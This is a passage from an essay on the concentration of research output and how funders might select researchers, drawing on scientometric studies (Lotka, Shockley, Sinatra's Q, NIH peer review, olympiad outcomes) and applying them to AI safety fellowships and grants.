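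If research output in AI safety were about as concentrated as in Polish science, the top six of the 604 people counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would produce about 11% of the work, as much as 65 average researchers. The top 60 would produce nearly half. Losing the top six would be a serious loss, but the other 598 would still do almost nine-tenths of the work.

AI safety may not look like this in a publication database. Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* online, and ARC did the same with its report on the stolen diamond, so a count of journal articles would miss both. A count would also treat coauthors as equals, which would overstate some people's output and understate others'. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* credits fifteen people, and each would get one paper, or a fifteenth of one, although three of them ran the vast majority of the experiments.

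A more basic difficulty is that these counts include only people who have produced something. Auerbach's tables leave out every physicist who never made an outstanding contribution. If there had been nine such physicists for each of the 1,325 he named, the top 1% of the whole group would have made about 44% of the contributions instead of 12%. Yudkowsky and Wentworth think most alignment researchers are like the omitted physicists, however many papers they publish. To check this by counting, someone would first have to decide which papers made progress on the central problem, and the two sides disagree about that.

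## How far the concentration reflects ability

Emil Abderhalden published as much as 104 average chemists, but Lotka's table doesn't show why. He may have been far more able than other chemists, or lucky in the problems he chose. His early papers may also have won him a laboratory and assistants, who helped him publish more. Differences in ability, luck, and the advantages of early success can each concentrate a field's output in a few people.

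In Price's urn model, output becomes very concentrated even though all the players start equal, so we can't infer the cause from concentration alone. The cause could be ability, luck or an early success, and each would lead a funder to a different decision. Someone who did well through ability should keep doing well. Someone who was merely lucky will probably do about as well as anyone else next time. If an early success made the difference, a funder could give other people the same start.

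### Multiplying modest advantages

In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, proposed an explanation based on ability. As a manager at Bell Labs, he had collected the publication records of staff at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and found that the number of papers per person was roughly lognormal. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the book *The Science of Science*, explains that this is odd because in most competitions the best are only slightly ahead of the rest. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics in 9.81 seconds, less than 1% faster than the runner-up.

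Shockley's answer was that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. A blog post by Raj Laboratory (2014) lists them: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with any changes the journal wants. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second, and so on, the rate at which someone publishes is proportional to

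p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

If one scientist is twice as good as another at making progress on a problem, knowing when to stop and getting papers submitted, and equally good at the other five steps, that scientist will publish eight times as much (2 × 2 × 2). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so output is lognormally distributed.

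One can also work backwards to see how large the advantages need to be. The latest Polish data imply a σ of 1.17. If skill at each of the eight steps varies independently and by the same amount, the logarithm of skill at each step needs a standard deviation of 1.17/√8, or 0.41. A scientist one standard deviation above the median at a step would then be about 50% better at it than the median scientist. If the same people are best at every step, the standard deviation only needs to be 1.17/8, or 0.15, which corresponds to an advantage of 16% per step.

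The arithmetic has limits because a chance can't exceed 100%. A scientist who already clears a hurdle 80% of the time can't become 50% better at it. The factors also don't have to be abilities. A student may get a good problem from a supervisor, useful criticism from nearby colleagues, and time to finish from a light teaching load. Multiplying these advantages also gives a lognormal distribution, so the shape of the distribution isn't evidence that talent produced it.

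### Separating the person from the luck

Researchers can learn more by comparing many papers by the same person. If a paper's success depended only on luck, a scientist's earlier papers would not help predict how well the next one will do.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) made this comparison for 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals. Each had a career of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and at least one paper every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received in its first ten years.

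A study of physicists' careers found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. The researchers called this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while the chemist John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But the timing looked the same after the researchers shuffled each person's papers, so it depended only on when people published most. After the researchers accounted for this, papers from later in a career were no better cited, on average, than earlier ones.

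The researchers then tested a model in which every paper by every physicist draws its citations from the same distribution, so that people differ only in how many papers they write. It didn't fit. Physicists whose other papers did well also had much bigger hits than the model allowed. So they added a personal factor, Q, and wrote the citations c of a paper as

c = Q × p

Here p is the paper's luck, drawn afresh each time from a distribution that is the same for everybody, and Q stays constant throughout a person's career. To estimate Q, one takes the logarithm of the citations to each of the person's papers, averages these to get m, and subtracts 0.92, the average logarithm of p:

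Q = e^(m − 0.92)

Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49, so their typical papers received about 25, 8 and 4 citations. The estimate of Q averages the logarithms of citation counts, which keeps a single hit from dominating it. If one of 100 papers had received 1,000 citations instead of 10, Q would rise by less than 5%.

Luck affects the citations of a single paper much more than the person who wrote it does. The logarithm of p, which represents luck, has a variance of 0.93, and the logarithm of Q, which represents the person, has a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation. A physicist at the 99th percentile for Q typically gets about three times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. A paper at the 99th percentile for luck gets about nine times as many as the same person's typical paper.

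Over a whole career, the person matters more than luck, because luck averages out. Over 30 papers, the variance that luck adds to m shrinks to 0.93/30, or 0.03, and Q accounts for about 87% of the differences between people. The same model therefore supports both the claim that scientific success is mostly luck, if that means the success of a single paper, and the claim that it is mostly the person, if that means a career.

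Q appears to be fairly stable. Sinatra and colleagues took 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each and estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of their careers. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

High-Q scientists also gain more from writing more papers. If two physicists each write 100 papers, one with a Q of 1.2 can expect their best paper to get about 30 citations, and one with a Q of 10 can expect 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. This resembles Yudkowsky's view that more work by the wrong people won't produce a breakthrough, but the two physicists are extreme cases. On the fitted curve, a Q of 1.2 is near the 5th percentile, and only about one physicist in 700 has a Q of 10.

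The model gives a more modest estimate of how much ten exceptional people could produce. If people differed only in Q, σ would be 0.46, and the ten best of a funder's 100,000 candidates would produce about 56 units, while a thousand people picked at random would produce 1,000. People with a high Q also tend to write more papers, though the correlation is only about 0.34. Including differences in the number of papers raises σ to 0.85 and the ten people's output to about 205 units. These figures are probably too low for a real pool of candidates, because everyone in the sample had lasted 20 years in physics and so had already passed several rounds of selection.

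Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to 28 fields in science, film, music and books. They measured success by citations to scientific papers, plays of songs, and the number of people who rated a film or book online. The biggest hit again fell at a random point in a career. Luck accounted for slightly over half of the variation between individual works in fields as different as hip-hop (50.7%), theoretical computer science (51.7%) and astronomy (55.5%).

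That is well below the 82% for the physicists. One likely reason is that the physicists all had long, steady careers and published in the same few journals, so they differed less from one another. The split between luck and the person therefore depends partly on which scientists are studied.

Later work also cast doubt on the assumption that Q is constant. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors. They confirmed that the biggest hit comes at a random point in a career, but found that the second biggest tends to come soon before or after it. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, a period when they published no more papers than usual but the papers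 were much better cited. Those who did usually had only one, and it typically lasted about 3.7 years.

A hot streak could come from a good idea that yields several papers, or from a period when a topic or a team is going well. Either way, some of what makes a researcher look exceptional is temporary. A funder who chooses someone during a streak may be paying for the less productive years after it.

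### Whether the personal factor is talent

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a person's ability to turn available knowledge into high-impact papers, but they say the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something else. They didn't know how much Q depended on a scientist's education, institution, gender or field. They did check the influence of coauthors, and found that leaving out any single collaborator barely changed Q.

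In film, Q can be a poor measure of talent. In Janosov and colleagues' data, Christopher Nolan has the highest Q of any director, at 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has a Q of 4.8. The researchers treat Curtiz as a director with one lucky hit. But they measured a film's impact by how many IMDb users had rated it, and Curtiz died in 1962, decades before the site existed. His low Q may mostly reflect that today's internet users watch few films from the 1930s.

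In science, a similar problem arises if researchers cite people because others already do. Mikhail Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced misprints in references, such as a wrong page number repeated across papers, and estimated that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. More recently, about 400 papers cited an article that never existed because their authors had forgotten to delete a made-up example from a publisher's template.

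*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) simulates a thousand scientists, none of whom has any talent. Each publishes 25 papers, and the first citations go to papers at random. After that, authors copy earlier citations, and are more likely to copy one if the cited scientist has more total citations. One citation in ten is a self-citation. The simulation runs for 20 six-month steps to match the ten years over which Sinatra and colleagues counted citations.

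In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If every paper had the same chance of being in the top 25, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The simulated scientists also appeared to have different Qs, with roughly the same spread as in the real data. Simkin also found that the 2016 study had miscalculated the pure-luck model's predictions, which made that model look worse than it was. The Q-model still fitted better after the correction.

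So a pattern that looks like talent can arise without it. This doesn't establish that scientists' Qs arose this way, and there is some evidence against it. If reputation drove citations, a scientist's papers should do better after the biggest hit than before it, but Sinatra and colleagues found no difference. Their test is not decisive, because it counts ten years of citations for each paper, and a paper published two years before the hit collects most of those after its author is already famous. But Simkin's simulation can't reproduce the finding that Q stays about the same from the first half of a career to the second, because its simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start.

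Simkin also looked at prizes, which don't depend directly on citation counts. Only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not among them. But fewer than 1% of all mathematicians were on the list, so the prizewinners were about 29 times as likely to be there as mathematicians overall. Simkin accepts that this couldn't have happened if citation were completely random. Citation counts seem to contain information about ability, but someone using them to look for the next Wiles would probably fail.

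In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (September 2026), Ibrahim and Zaki separate a lasting personal factor from momentum, the temporary boost that one success gives to the next. They studied programmers who publish packages on the website GitHub. Packages are pieces of free code that others can build into their own software. Ibrahim and Zaki measured the impact of a programmer's work by how many other packages came to depend on it, directly or through one other package. Their main analysis covered 14,091 careers, and they repeated it on a second group of programmers they had set aside beforehand.

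As in science, a programmer's biggest hit came at a nearly random point, with a slight lean towards the start of a career. To find the lasting factor, Ibrahim and Zaki compared works by the same person. A lasting advantage should make all of a person's works similar in impact, however far apart they are, while momentum should fade as the distance grows. So they fitted the curve

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

where r(k) is the correlation in impact between works k places apart, A is the part that lasts, and Bρᵏ is the part that fades. A was about 0.25, meaning that the lasting factor explained a quarter of the variation in impact. They also calculated A/(A + B), the lasting factor's share of everything that made one work resemble the next, and got about a fifth.

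The figure of a fifth is uncertain. Nobody had recorded which packages depended on which between January 2020 and August 2022, so Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the missing values from those on either side. Estimated values change more smoothly than real ones, which makes momentum look stronger. When they left out the affected measurements, the share rose to 35% in one half of the data and 100% in the other. The formula may also exaggerate momentum. With their figures, the curve gives a correlation of about 1.34 at a distance of zero (A + B), but no correlation can exceed 1.

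Ibrahim and Zaki are more confident that a lasting factor exists, but they decline to call it ability, for three reasons. Sinatra and colleagues' model works equally well if Q reflects education or institution. Experiments with artificial music markets have shown that popularity can diverge from quality when people see what others have chosen. And Simkin has argued that Q depends more on promotion than on the quality of the work. They are also cautious because programmers on GitHub accept contributions at different rates depending on the contributor's apparent gender and country. They prefer the term "positional advantage", which includes skill, visibility and a person's place on the platform.

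A lasting advantage of position still matters to a funder, because a well-placed researcher will probably keep producing well-cited work. But the funder could also put other people in good positions. If Q depends a lot on having had a good supervisor or working at the right institution, the mentorship that Kidd recommends could create more high-Q researchers. A short list of exceptional people would then partly be a list of those who had already received such help.

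### How much success feeds itself

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton named cumulative advantage in science the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. The effect is hard to measure because the people who win early grants may also be better scientists, who would have outperformed their peers even without the money.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt got round this in 2018 by comparing young scientists in the Netherlands who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed one. Their review scores were nearly identical, so the two groups should have been about equally able. According to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much funding over the next eight years and were 1.5 times as likely to become full professors. Later reviewers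 rated them more favourably, and 60% of them entered later competitions, compared with 40% of the narrow losers.

The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison with 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who hadn't. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. The researchers concluded that the early grant caused about 3 points of the 11-point gap and the rest came from differences between the applicants. The difference near the cut-off could, on its own, be due to chance, but a statistical model covering all 109,624 applications also showed an effect.

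Previous winners were more likely to apply again, but reviewers did not clearly favour them. Near the cut-off, scientists who won the early grant did not go on to write better-cited papers than those who missed it. Early success therefore leads to more funding. This study found little evidence that the funding makes a scientist's typical paper more influential, though it could still pay for more papers.

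The 8 points that the grant didn't cause are not a measure of ability, because some applicants may already have had better-known supervisors or won prizes before the early grant. A comparison around one cut-off also captures the effect of only one of the many successes in a career.

Credit for teamwork is another way that success leads to more recorded success. Suppose a professor has ten students, each of whom writes two papers a year with the professor as the only coauthor. The professor has 20 papers a year and each student has two. Dividing the credit for each paper equally gives the professor ten and each student one, so the professor still appears ten times as productive. A good professor may deserve much of this credit, since Kidd argues that the person who sets the direction determines what everybody else achieves. But the tenfold difference isn't evidence that the professor could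 do ten students' work alone.

Credit can also go to people with little say in the research. *Productivity of a Scientist* mentions laboratory technicians whose names are on hundreds of papers, sometimes as many as a thousand, although few people would regard them as the source of the ideas. Ibrahim and Zaki's results also depended on how they divided credit. The lasting factor typically explained about 24% of the variation in impact when they divided credit by each person's share of the contributions, but only 12% when they split it equally among the main contributors.

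### Reading fairness from the shape of the tail

Some researchers hope to tell from the distribution itself whether it came from skill or from success leading to more success. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) compares American scientists' research grants with the victories of German fighter pilots in the Second World War and the medals of Olympic swimmers and fencers.

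They expected the distribution to take one of three shapes. If early winners use their gains to shut out everyone else, its upper tail should follow a power law. If skilled people compete repeatedly under fairly even conditions, it should be lognormal. If success is easy to come by and one win hardly affects the next, the tail should be thinner still, as in the distribution of how many heads someone tosses in a row.

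A lognormal distribution fitted best in all five main datasets, including 1,323 computer scientists with grants from the National Science Foundation and 524 biologists with grants from the National Institutes of Health. A power law fitted best only for particular periods, among German pilots who entered combat in 1940, when highly trained men faced less prepared opponents, and among American swimmers after 1980, when Michael Phelps and a few others won a large share of the medals.

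For biologists who won their first grants between 1996 and 2000, the distribution with the thinnest tail fitted best, though only slightly better than the lognormal. The National Institutes of Health was doubling its budget around that time, so grants were easier to get. Biologists' abilities can't have changed much in five years. If the shift was real, it suggests that the concentration of grants depends on how much money is available as well as on who applies.

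These results are evidence against the most extreme kind of cumulative advantage, in which one or two people take nearly everything, but they are much weaker evidence that skill explains the concentration that does exist. If each success multiplies a person's later chances by a random amount, output will become lognormal even among people of equal ability. Shockley's hurdles, a series of lucky breaks and a moderate Matthew effect can all produce the same curve. Zhukov and colleagues also note that the leading departments hold a disproportionate share of grants, in biology more than in computer science, and a department's advantages help everyone who works there.

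### Why pay can exaggerate the differences

People who believe that some AI researchers are exceptional often cite salaries as evidence. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that pay ranges from around $50,000 a year for a postdoc to over $30 million for a star at a leading company. The stars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn about $1 million. If companies pay one researcher a hundred times as much as another, the first may seem a hundred times as good.

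The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can lead to enormous differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people can't replace that person. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. No organiser could have replaced him with two slightly slower sprinters. Even the best plumber can serve only a limited number of customers, because a plumber can mend only one sink at a time.

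AI research meets both conditions, according to Epoch AI. ChatGPT had almost a billion users when the article appeared, and a researcher who improves the underlying model improves it for all of them. If an improvement is worth one cent a month to each user, it is worth about $120 million a year. A company would then have reason to pay tens of millions for a researcher only slightly more likely to find it than the next candidate. Hiring more people is a poor substitute, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and somebody has to judge which ones are worth running.

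Other things also raise AI researchers' pay. Companies believe they are in a race, so a small improvement in their chances of winning may seem worth almost any price. A researcher who changes employers brings knowledge of expensive experiments that the new employer hasn't run. Some of the best-paid researchers manage teams, so their pay partly reflects what other people produce.

This evidence doesn't rule out that the best AI researchers are much better than the rest. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, and the existing tests use small, isolated tasks. A hundredfold gap in pay is compatible with a hundredfold gap in quality or with a very small one. Pay can also understate the differences. Shockley noticed that the best-paid scientists of his time earned at most about twice as much as their peers, although some published many times as much.

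The superstar effect can support the case for a few exceptional people even if ability varies little. If one sound alignment method could make every powerful AI system safe, a researcher with a slightly better chance of finding it could be far more valuable than a nearly equal colleague. But Rosen's other condition, that less able people are poor substitutes for the most able, would also have to hold. If five good researchers together have a better chance than the best one alone, the funder should hire the five.

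## Whether exceptional researchers can be recognised in advance

A funder who believes that the best researchers are far better than the rest still has to choose among people who haven't done the work yet. If reviewers can pick out the best candidates, it makes sense to admit a few and support them well. Otherwise, the only way to get the best people is to admit many and see who does the best work. Two funders who agree about how unequal researchers are could therefore run opposite programmes because they disagree about how well reviewers can pick them.

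80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* gives the example of a lottery. The winnings go to very few people, but every ticket has the same chance, so knowing how unequal past winnings were doesn't help anyone choose a ticket for the next draw.

### What a noisy rating can achieve

Most ratings of people fall somewhere between a lottery and perfect foresight. Suppose reviewers give each candidate a score S, and the scores follow the standard bell curve. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a candidate's later output is

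σ(rS + √(1 − r²) × E)

As before, r is the correlation between the ratings and the logarithm of output. E is another draw from the bell curve and represents everything the reviewers couldn't see. Averaging over E, candidates with the same score S have a mean output proportional to e^(rσS). Expected output is therefore lognormal with a spread of rσ instead of σ, so the top-share formula becomes Φ(rσ − z). The table shows the shares of output that the top-rated candidates would produce if everyone got a place and σ were 1.28, the value from the 10/50 rule.

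| Correlation r | Share of the top-rated 1% | Share of the top-rated 10% | Share of the top-rated half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 26% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 18% | 65% |
| 0 (a lottery) | 1% | 10% | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a fellowship that admits the top-rated 10% gets people who produce 2.6 times as much as the average applicant. That gain is well worth having if each place takes up a good mentor's time. But the rejected applicants could have produced 74% of the total output, and they would include about half of those who would have ended up in the top 1%. If the fellowship admitted only the top-rated 1%, it would miss about seven in eight of those people.

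A broad course has less reason to be selective, because each extra place costs little. Admitting the better-rated half of applicants keeps 74% of the potential output, and the organisers can watch those people work before anyone has to choose fellows.

80,000 Hours advises employers in fields like research to invest heavily in advertising and selection. Suppose a fellowship has 100 places and its ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with later output. If it attracted 10,000 applicants instead of 1,000, its fellows would produce about 1.8 times as much, provided the extra applicants were as good as the others, though SPAR's experience suggests they wouldn't be. With 1,000 applicants, better selection that raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the fellows' output by about 40%.

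A cautious committee can also do worse than chance. When σ is 1.28, mean output is 2.3 times the median, because a few very productive people pull up the mean. A committee that always chose median performers to avoid failures would therefore get less than half of what it would get, on average, by choosing at random.

### Predicting from a person's record

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd looked for evidence that future performance is as unequal, and as predictable, as people often assume. They concluded that ex ante performance is heavy-tailed "in at least one relevant domain: science". They guessed that this is common in complex work, but called the guess debatable. After their review, they were slightly less confident that extreme differences are predictable.

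Much of the evidence that exceptional researchers can be recognised in advance comes from Q, Sinatra and colleagues' measure of the personal factor in a scientist's citations. Estimates of Q from the first 6, 10 or 15 years of a career identified future Nobel laureates better than total citations did, while the number of papers a scientist had written did barely better than chance.

Q is less useful to a funder than this suggests. It depends on citations over ten years, so an estimate based on someone's first six years of papers isn't available until sixteen years after their first paper. The estimate can also be badly wrong. Daniel and Todd report that h-index forecasts based on a scientist's first 20 papers missed by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of those with long, productive careers. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least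 h citations each.

Even knowing every researcher's Q exactly would reveal only modest differences between them. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the top 1% by Q could expect to receive 3.1% of the citations, even though Q is lognormal and so counts as heavy-tailed.

Commenters on Daniel and Todd's review objected to the term "heavy-tailed" because a manager can't tell from it how much of the total output the best people produce. Daniel and Todd themselves advise looking at the share produced by top performers instead of just classifying distributions as heavy-tailed or not, so the disagreement was largely about emphasis.

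Commenters also complained that the examples measured success instead of the quality of the work. For example, the top 1% of successful novelists stay on the *New York Times* bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it, but this could be another superstar effect.

Tests of general mental ability can predict performance much sooner than citations can. Daniel and Todd found estimates of the correlation between test scores and job performance ranging from 0.22 to 0.65. The estimates vary partly because researchers disagreed about how to correct for the fact that employers see the performance only of people they hired.

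### How well reviewers pick winners

Funders have difficulty judging how well review scores predict a project's success, because they mostly see results from applications that scored well. A basketball scout who studied only professional players might similarly conclude that height hardly matters, because all of them are tall. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has the largest record of expert judgements in science. Its panels give each application a percentile score, where zero is best, and the NIH funds the applications with the best scores until the money runs out.

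Two economists examined 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. A peer-review score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after they controlled for the applicant's publications, experience, previous grants and institution. The reviewers apparently found information about a project's prospects in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It considered only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the correlation between scores and productivity was only about 0.09. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

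The correlation among all applicants is probably higher. A standard correction is

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation in the selected group, R is the estimate for everyone, and u is how many times more widely the scores vary among all applicants than among the selected ones. The scores in Fang and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, compared with about 29 for a full set of percentiles. This makes u about 5.2 and R about 0.4. But that assumes citations would keep falling at the same rate all the way to the hundredth percentile, and nobody can check this for applications that never got any money. If the reviewers' underlying judgements follow a bell curve, u is only about 2.1 and R is about 0.2.

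So a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 between ratings and later output seems reasonable for experts who read detailed proposals in an established field. At 0.3, the top-rated 10% of applicants would produce 18% of the output, compared with 50% if the ratings predicted output perfectly.

The reviewers seemed able to recognise roughly the best 2% of proposals, but not to rank the next 18%. Grants with scores of 2 or better received clearly more citations than the others, but among grants with scores between 3 and 20, the score made little difference. A Canadian programme that rates inventions shows a similar pattern. Many inventors carry on after a bad rating, so it is possible to see how the poorly rated ideas turned out. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, and none of those with the lowest rating did. These results are some encouragement for a funder who wants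 to back only a handful of people, although reviewers in both cases were judging a particular project and not a person's whole future.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best fifth of the applications and then draw lots among them. If r is 0.3 and there is money for one applicant in ten, the people chosen this way would produce about 16% of the total output, compared with 18% if the funder simply chose the top-rated tenth. The funder would lose a little output, but reviewers wouldn't have to make distinctions they can't make reliably. The funder could also learn how good its ratings are by comparing the output of higher-rated and lower-rated winners of the draw.

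### Promise in youth

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that early selection hardly works. It reviews data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and chess players, and finds that the best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. In sport, 82% of international-level juniors never reached that level as adults, and 72% of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. Nearly 90% of the people in these two groups therefore belonged to only one.

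But early performance can be a useful predictor even when the overlap is this small. If early and adult performance had a correlation of 0.5, about 93% of the people who were in the top 1% at either age would be there at only one of the two ages. In the sports data, 18% of international-level juniors went on to compete internationally as adults, a far higher proportion than among ordinary teenagers.

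Güllich and colleagues also report that, among the very best adults, those who performed better early in life tended to reach a lower peak. Michel Nivard replies that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, and that the reversal comes from studying only the elite (quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, 2025). *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes a similar criticism of research on expertise.

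Selection can have this effect. Suppose a fellowship admits people with excellent grades or excellent research experience. Fellows with poor grades will all have strong experience, so among the fellows, grades may look useless or even harmful. A programme that studied only its own fellows might stop asking for grades, although they had helped it choose well. But merely leaving out the weaker adults would normally shrink a positive correlation without reversing it, so Nivard's explanation depends on how people came to count as elite.

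Mathematics provides better evidence, because the International Mathematical Olympiad has given teenagers from many countries the same problems. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.3% more citations. A contestant who scored one standard deviation (11 points) above the average could expect about 1.6 times as many citations as an average contestant.

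Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between scores and the logarithm of citations. National competitions had already selected the contestants, so the correlation among all school pupils is probably higher. Part of the 0.3 correlation reflects who chose to become a mathematician, since only about 22% of contestants took a doctorate in mathematics. But according to Daniel and Todd, among those who did, each additional point was still associated with about 4% more citations.

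The differences are larger at the top. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. The Fields Medal may favour people who show promise early, because winners can't be over 40, so *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) looked at major science prizes in general. It found that 3% of mathematics gold medallists win one. Medallists from all the science olympiads win about 10% of the most prestigious prizes.

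A funder could reasonably use these results to argue for either approach. Olympiad gold medallists are far more likely to win a major prize than typical graduates of a good university, but 97 of every 100 medallists won't win one, and about 90% of the prizes go to people who never won an olympiad medal. Some of those prizewinners were young before the competitions became popular.

An earlier version of the study, by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), found that mathematics contestants had won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than contestants from the physics or informatics olympiads had won in any field. Mathematical talent evidently carries over to other subjects. It is less clear whether this includes conceptual alignment research, since Yudkowsky's doubt about hiring geniuses concerned fields without quick feedback.

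Opportunity mattered as well as talent. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers, and received 56% fewer citations, than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. A funder who judged people by their publications would overlook some of the talented people the test had identified.

Attempts to predict success from AI researchers' early careers have the same problem. Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024), in *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, trained machine-learning models on 46,341 publications. The most useful predictors were how many articles junior researchers had written, how varied the disciplines in their groups were, and how well connected they were to other authors. Connections and a good group, like a high Q, may partly reflect a good start.

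### References and trials in AI safety

Nobody can yet calculate r for alignment research, because it has no agreed measure of later success. A fellowship can count how many of its alumni get jobs in the field, but that count partly reflects the programme's reputation, especially when employers rely on its mentors' recommendations.

The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Without that experience, they wanted a reference from a researcher they knew, whose standards they understood. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

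Relying on references may be sensible for an employer that would be badly harmed by a bad hire. Someone who has worked with a candidate for months has seen things that a CV leaves out, including research taste, or skill at choosing worthwhile questions and experiments. But it favours people who already know someone in the field. The physics postdoc whom Wentworth would like to recruit might have no reference that an AI safety employer could interpret. A good reference may also come from someone who shares the field's mistakes. In Wentworth's story, Bob's supervisor would probably praise him sincerely for steady progress on an easier problem.

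MATS's interviewees suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of every fellow, covering taste, speed, communication and independence. They also wanted longer than a three-month project to judge a candidate's independence. Yet some proposed four-week trials, which would produce less research but let a programme assess four or five times as many people.

A short trial can be the better choice even if it is less accurate. Suppose an employer wants to hire ten people and can watch either 100 candidates for three months or 400 for four weeks. If performance in the longer trial has a correlation of 0.6 with later output, the ten people hired will produce about three times as much as the average candidate. The shorter trial does equally well with a correlation of only about 0.4, provided that the 300 extra candidates are as good as the first 100. The shorter trial would be a poor choice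 if independence, which takes longest to show, matters most.

### Paying for finished work

Funders can avoid some of this guesswork by waiting until the work exists. *How Effective is Peer Review?* (Li, 2015) distinguishes "push" funding, such as grants, which pays for research in advance, from "pull" funding, such as patents, which rewards finished innovations. Grant funders may fail to pick winners. Patents avoid this problem, but they encourage only work that somebody can sell, and they can make the results expensive to use. A charitable prize for alignment research needn't have either fault, since the funder can choose problems with no commercial value and require the winners to publish.

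Researchers competing for a prize still bear the risk of failure. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $1 million has an expected payout of $50,000, but will most likely get nothing for a year of work. People with savings or a secure academic job can take that risk more easily than a talented student from a poor country. Agarwal and Gaule think that supporting talented young people in advance could usefully complement rewards for discoveries.

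Prizes also work only if judges can recognise a good answer. They can recognise a better monitor of AI misbehaviour much more easily than a better statement of the alignment problem. If Christiano is right that checking research is usually much easier than producing it, a prize can reward someone no committee would have chosen beforehand. But prize judges will make the same mistakes as grant reviewers if Yudkowsky is right that few people can recognise real progress.

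A funder could also combine the two by giving many people small grants and then longer support to those who do well. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the average applicant would produce one unit a year, and the funder can pay for 750 years of work. Using ratings with a correlation of 0.3, it could support the best 150 for five years each and get about 1,290 units. Alternatively, it could fund all 1,000 for three months and then support the best 100 for five years. If the trial raises the correlation to 0.5, those 100 will produce about 1,300 units, and the trial adds 250.

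In this example, the trial is therefore worthwhile mainly because of the work people do during it. If newcomers need all three months to learn the subject and produce nothing useful, the advantage almost disappears. The funder would also have to find supervisors for 1,000 people at once instead of 150.

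## What additional researchers add to a field and what they cost it

The comparisons so far between ten researchers and a thousand add up what each person produces. Adding works for some research. If one team tests a model for deception and another tests whether it helps people build weapons, the field gets both results. But if ten people prove the same theorem, the field gains only one. How much a thousand newcomers would add to AI safety depends on which case is more typical.

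### Sums, maximums and waiting times

If efforts simply add up, ten times as many equally good people produce ten times as much.

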